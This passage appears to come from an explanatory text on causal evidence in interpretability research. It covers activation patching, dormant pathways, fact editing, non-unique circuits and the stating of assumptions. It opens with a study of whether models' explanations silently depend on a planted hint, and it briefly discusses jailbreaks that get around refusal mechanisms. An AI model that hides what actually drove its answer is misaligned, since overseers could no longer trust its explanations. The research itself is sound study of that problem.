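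The hint clearly influenced the answers. An explanation may also depend on the hint without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for such dependence inside the networks. The tests changed which wrong option the hint pointed to but kept the answer the model had to explain the same. Three standard kinds of evidence looked promising at first.

**Important components.** In earlier work with a different hint, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect on the answer. That was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers, so the method could detect a large effect. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions and 1.85 on an independent set. Eftekharizadeh had set a minimum ratio of 2 in advance, so the result did not count as evidence.

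The study tested whether a model's explanation used information from its original decision by copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. Most of the resulting change in the explanation's next-word probabilities came from inserting activations from another run, whichever hint they carried. Activations from the original run changed the probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, while activations from a run with the other hint changed them by 0.189. In a version that also kept the prompts the same length, the difference between the two hints was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

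Eftekharizadeh also found directions in the activations that predicted which option the hint had named, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94 in each model. Eftekharizadeh then removed this information and measured how far the explanation's next-word probabilities moved towards those under the other hint, on a scale where 1 would match the effect of changing the hint itself.

In one model, removing the direction had no detectable effect. In another, replacing its value had a detectable effect, but only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the hint. The largest effect, 0.28%, came from removing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B. This was clearly larger than the effect of random directions with similar statistical properties, so a study that used only those directions as a control could have reported a confirmation.

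The other control fitted a direction with the same method but scrambled the hints' labels. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the two interventions changed the activations by similar amounts. The rule set in advance required the control's share to be reliably below 50%. The control was imperfect because scrambling also changed which options the fitting method compared with one another, but it showed that much of the effect did not depend on identifying the hint correctly.

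Despite these failures, the hint could still have influenced the explanations through other components, or through a pattern that a single direction does not capture. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that these tests leave causal use "not established."

Results from a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, show that a readable direction can be weak evidence of influence. The hint changed this model's answers less than half as often as those of Llama-3.2-3B, but the direction was almost as easy to recover, with an $R^2$ of 0.941 compared with 0.955. Removing the direction had no clear effect on the explanation. Replacing its value with the value for the other hint had about 0.05% of the effect of changing the hint itself, and this result passed the rule set in advance.

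Even in this success, the larger effect could have come from the size of the change to the activations, regardless of what the direction represented. The real intervention changed the activations about three times as much as the control with scrambled labels and about twelve times as much as the random directions. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the imbalance without changing the rule. Separating the two explanations would require a new experiment in which the real intervention and its controls change the activations by the same amount.

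## What can a successful intervention on a model fail to prove?

A successful intervention shows that setting certain activations to certain values changes a model's output on the prompts tested. Researchers often conclude more than this, for example that they have found the mechanism behind a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They based these readings on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than wrong results.

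### Sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

In the earlier example of a language model that refuses harmful requests, a classifier that predicts refusal from a layer's activations does not show that the layer computes refusal. Replacing those activations may make the model refuse more often, but Joshi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, and that the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A change that would have produced a refusal on one prompt may not produce one on another.

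A component is sufficient for a behaviour if setting it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour would not occur without it. It is unique if no other component could do the same job. In the toy network that outputs the maximum of its two heads, each head is sufficient, but neither is necessary or unique. Roughly the same is true of GPT-2's name movers and their backups.

Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions, but add that a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed. Disabling a name mover head in GPT-2 barely changes the model's answer if the backup heads can compensate, but it can have a much larger effect if the backups are held at their original values. Both results are correct, because the first measurement includes the backup heads' response and the second excludes it. No single experiment can establish uniqueness, because researchers have to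 search for alternatives and rule them out.

### Pathways that the network does not normally use

An intervention can also produce the right output by a route that plays no part in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

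The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run on $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third unit instead also gives 5. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the first two units carry the signal, although the patch worked by activating the second unit, which is otherwise always 0.

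Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Anna and Tom. They looked for the signal that carries the position of the repeated name, first or second, to the name movers. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts, and found one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect anything later.

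| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

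A fall of more than 100% means that the network on average gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that has no effect by itself, and patching the whole layer shifts the output slightly toward the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. After the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search even found a direction with a stronger effect.

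The developers of distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue, among other things, that the test rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third unit's direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which cannot affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which can. Patching only the second part from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies the unit that carries the signal as an illusion.

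This counterexample depends on whether we rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching. If we do, patching along it gives 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5, because the toy network has only one output and so only one direction that matters. The test accepts both directions with rescaling and rejects both without it, so we can't use the toy network to tell whether the test works in GPT-2.

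Wu and colleagues also argue that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of nearly half the logit difference large for one component, because three such components together would change the answer. The objection is stronger on a second task, recalling facts, because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts and may do nothing more general than return the other answer.

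Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8 but hardly at all in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what the MLP result means. One could say that the layer carries two signals that cancel in ordinary runs, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Either way, patching the whole layer is an easy check. If that has no effect but patching one direction within the layer has a large one, the direction's effect is poor evidence that the layer normally passes on the signal.

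### The choice of replacement value

To remove a component's influence, researchers must replace its value with another. Suppose a component is always close to 5, and later layers work properly only if it is above 3. Setting it to 0 makes the answer wrong, so the component seems essential, but setting it to its average of 5 changes nothing, so it seems irrelevant. The network needs the component even though it carries no information about the prompt. A paper that reports only one of these tests can easily mislead readers.

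A value copied from another prompt keeps the component within its normal range, but that value may never occur together with the activations in the rest of the network. If we patch only one direction, even the component's own activation vector can be new, as $(3, 2, 1)$ was in the toy network.

Sparse autoencoders add another difficulty because they reproduce a network's activations imperfectly. Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 8, and suppressing a feature lowers the reconstruction to 5. Replacing the activation with 5 lowers it by 5, although the feature accounts for only 3 of that. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe the remedy, which is to add the reconstruction error of 2 back to the 5 and use 7 as the new value. They warn that even this value may lie outside the model's natural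 range, and suggest comparing it with naturally occurring replacement values.

### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer where an experiment locates a fact is the best place to edit that fact. The test used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could produce correctly. Each fact was located by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its subject. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. With noise on "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the clean values at one word in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

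They next used the editing method ROME to make the model give a false answer, changing one MLP layer at a time. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

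ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues also tried editing methods closer to tracing, including one that forced the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

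They concluded that tracing finds where a model carries a fact's information in ordinary runs, while the success of an edit depends on where a change can override that information. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. In their view, the result does not invalidate tracing. They tested two models, both of modest size by current standards, on short English statements of fact.

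Makelov and colleagues later showed that ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to changing activations along one direction in an MLP layer. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the edits' success scores fell below 0.001. This suggests that an edit can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) studied truthfulness instead of single facts. With an earlier, simpler steering method, attention heads that researchers had linked to truthfulness looked very different from random ones. The paper then searched for the best possible intervention at each set of heads. The best intervention at the chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but the best interventions at 16 random heads were often just as effective. Successful steering was therefore no evidence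 that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads, though the experiment doesn't show that it is located elsewhere. When researchers optimise an intervention to produce a result, they need to compare it with a control that has been optimised equally.

### Several circuits can pass the same tests

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

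They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures that could compute XOR and searching for neurons that might represent the steps of each. They found 159 ways of matching the neurons to one of the procedures, and each match correctly predicted the result of every intervention. Both procedures had such matches, so even perfect predictions did not show which one the network used.

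As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the search still found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement between explanations, because many of the circuits overlap and two explanations count as different even if they only place the same procedure in different neurons. The test for circuits was also lenient, since it checked only that a circuit was sufficient. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal justification for every part an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because in their experiments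 that could not narrow the candidates to one. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so we don't know how many would pass the test.

In language models, the circuit that researchers find also depends on their sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a component's importance as an average over all prompts of a certain kind, which researchers have to estimate from a limited number. On the task with Anna and Tom, they measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, which varied widely from prompt to prompt. Faster methods such as attribution patching added further errors. Choosing a circuit then magnified small differences, because a slight change in a connection's estimated effect can move it across the threshold for inclusion.

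They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the data and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections both circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. If one circuit has connections A, B and C and another has B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4. The circuits changed considerably with the sample, the wording of the prompts and the type of intervention. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable a circuit is.

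Better methods can remove part of this instability. Attribution patching with integrated gradients scores a component by multiplying its total change by the average slope along the path between two prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improved on this by multiplying the change at each step by the slope at that step and adding the results. Suppose a component rises from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 1, and stays at 4 in the second half, where the slope is 0. It has changed the output by 4, but the older method gives it a score of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, while the new method gives it $4 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 4$. Across new samples, circuits found with the new method overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with the older one.

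Circuits can also differ between wordings because the model handles those wordings differently. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement formed two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Averaging over more prompts would not reveal a single true circuit in this case. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. A more modest response is to name the templates that a circuit covers.

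They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit that scores well on average can score very badly on individual prompts, because faithfulness is a ratio. If the full network's effect on a prompt is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.3, the faithfulness is 3 instead of 1, even though the effects differ by only 0.2.

### Do papers state their assumptions?

Each of these gaps corresponds to an assumption that a paper could state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the outcome measure captures the behaviour in question. They audited 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. By their count, 19 to 26 of the papers supported a causal claim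 with a good score on some test, such as faithfulness, without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed.

The audit has serious limits. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the results do not show how common the problem is. The two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether the full paper has a section on assumptions. An earlier audit of ten papers searched the main texts and also found no such section, but it had only one coder, and six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions at least in part. In the larger audit, the coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The range from 19 to 26 reflects two ways of settling disagreements about the other question.

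The proposed rule does not depend on these counts. It borrows a custom from economics, where papers that claim a causal effect say what the claim rests on. A paper on the inside of a model would have to:

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them;
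4. test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests. The fourth requirement matters most for avoiding boilerplate. It would have required a paper on the circuit behind the task with Anna and Tom to test for dormant pathways or say what would reveal them. Instead, readers had to wait for a later paper to raise the question.

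### Does a method that works need a causal explanation?

Some researchers would respond to these problems by setting a more modest goal. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks that bring an important goal closer, and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests more often and does no damage elsewhere, it may not matter whether the model normally refuses through the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues similarly note that having many valid explanations isn't a problem for someone who only needs to predict or control a model.

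This approach also reveals methods that explain a model better than they control it. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, the goal was to make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one built from sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two were applied at different layers, so the features may not fully explain the gap. Still, someone who wanted to control the language would have chosen the first method, whatever the features revealed about the model.

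Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the situations that matter. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers of activations that fail on new kinds of data. In their view, researchers can predict such failures if they state their causal assumptions, because those assumptions specify what has to stay the same for a result to transfer.

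The pragmatists are right about narrow claims. Researchers can show that an intervention reduces harmful answers without explaining the mechanism, provided they test it on fresh prompts drawn from the same source as those in actual use. But they cannot test it in advance on some prompts, such as jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. They need some other reason to expect the same effect on such prompts, and knowing how the model decides to refuse could provide one. Even with an explanation, the effect may not transfer. A circuit that holds for one sentence template may fail for the next, so researchers who rely on a mechanism also have to keep testing it on new inputs.

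### Effects on the output and effects in the world

Suppose researchers find a component that represents asthma in a neural network trained on the pneumonia records, and it is necessary, sufficient and unique. Suppressing it raises the predicted risk of death. By itself, this result is no evidence of what asthma does to patients, and neither is the effect of changing the asthma entry in a patient's record.

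Experiments on a network cannot distinguish between two situations that would give it the same training data. For example, two groups of hospitals could have identical records. In the first, asthmatics survive more often because doctors send them to intensive care. In the second, intensive care makes no difference, and asthmatics survive more often because they recognise breathing problems early and come to hospital sooner. Training on either set of records, with the same random choices, produces the same network, so every intervention on it has the same result. But sending asthmatics home would cause more deaths in the first group and not in the second.

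A language model may contain more information, because it was trained on what doctors write about asthma. Intervening on the model can show which components its answer depends on, but not whether the answer is true. That depends on the evidence behind the texts, which the intervention does not examine.

A change to a model can have consequences outside the model once people act on its output. If a hospital admits patients according to predicted risk, suppressing the asthma component will change who is admitted and may change who survives. To measure the effect on survival, the hospital would have to randomly assign patients to the original or the altered model and compare survival rates.
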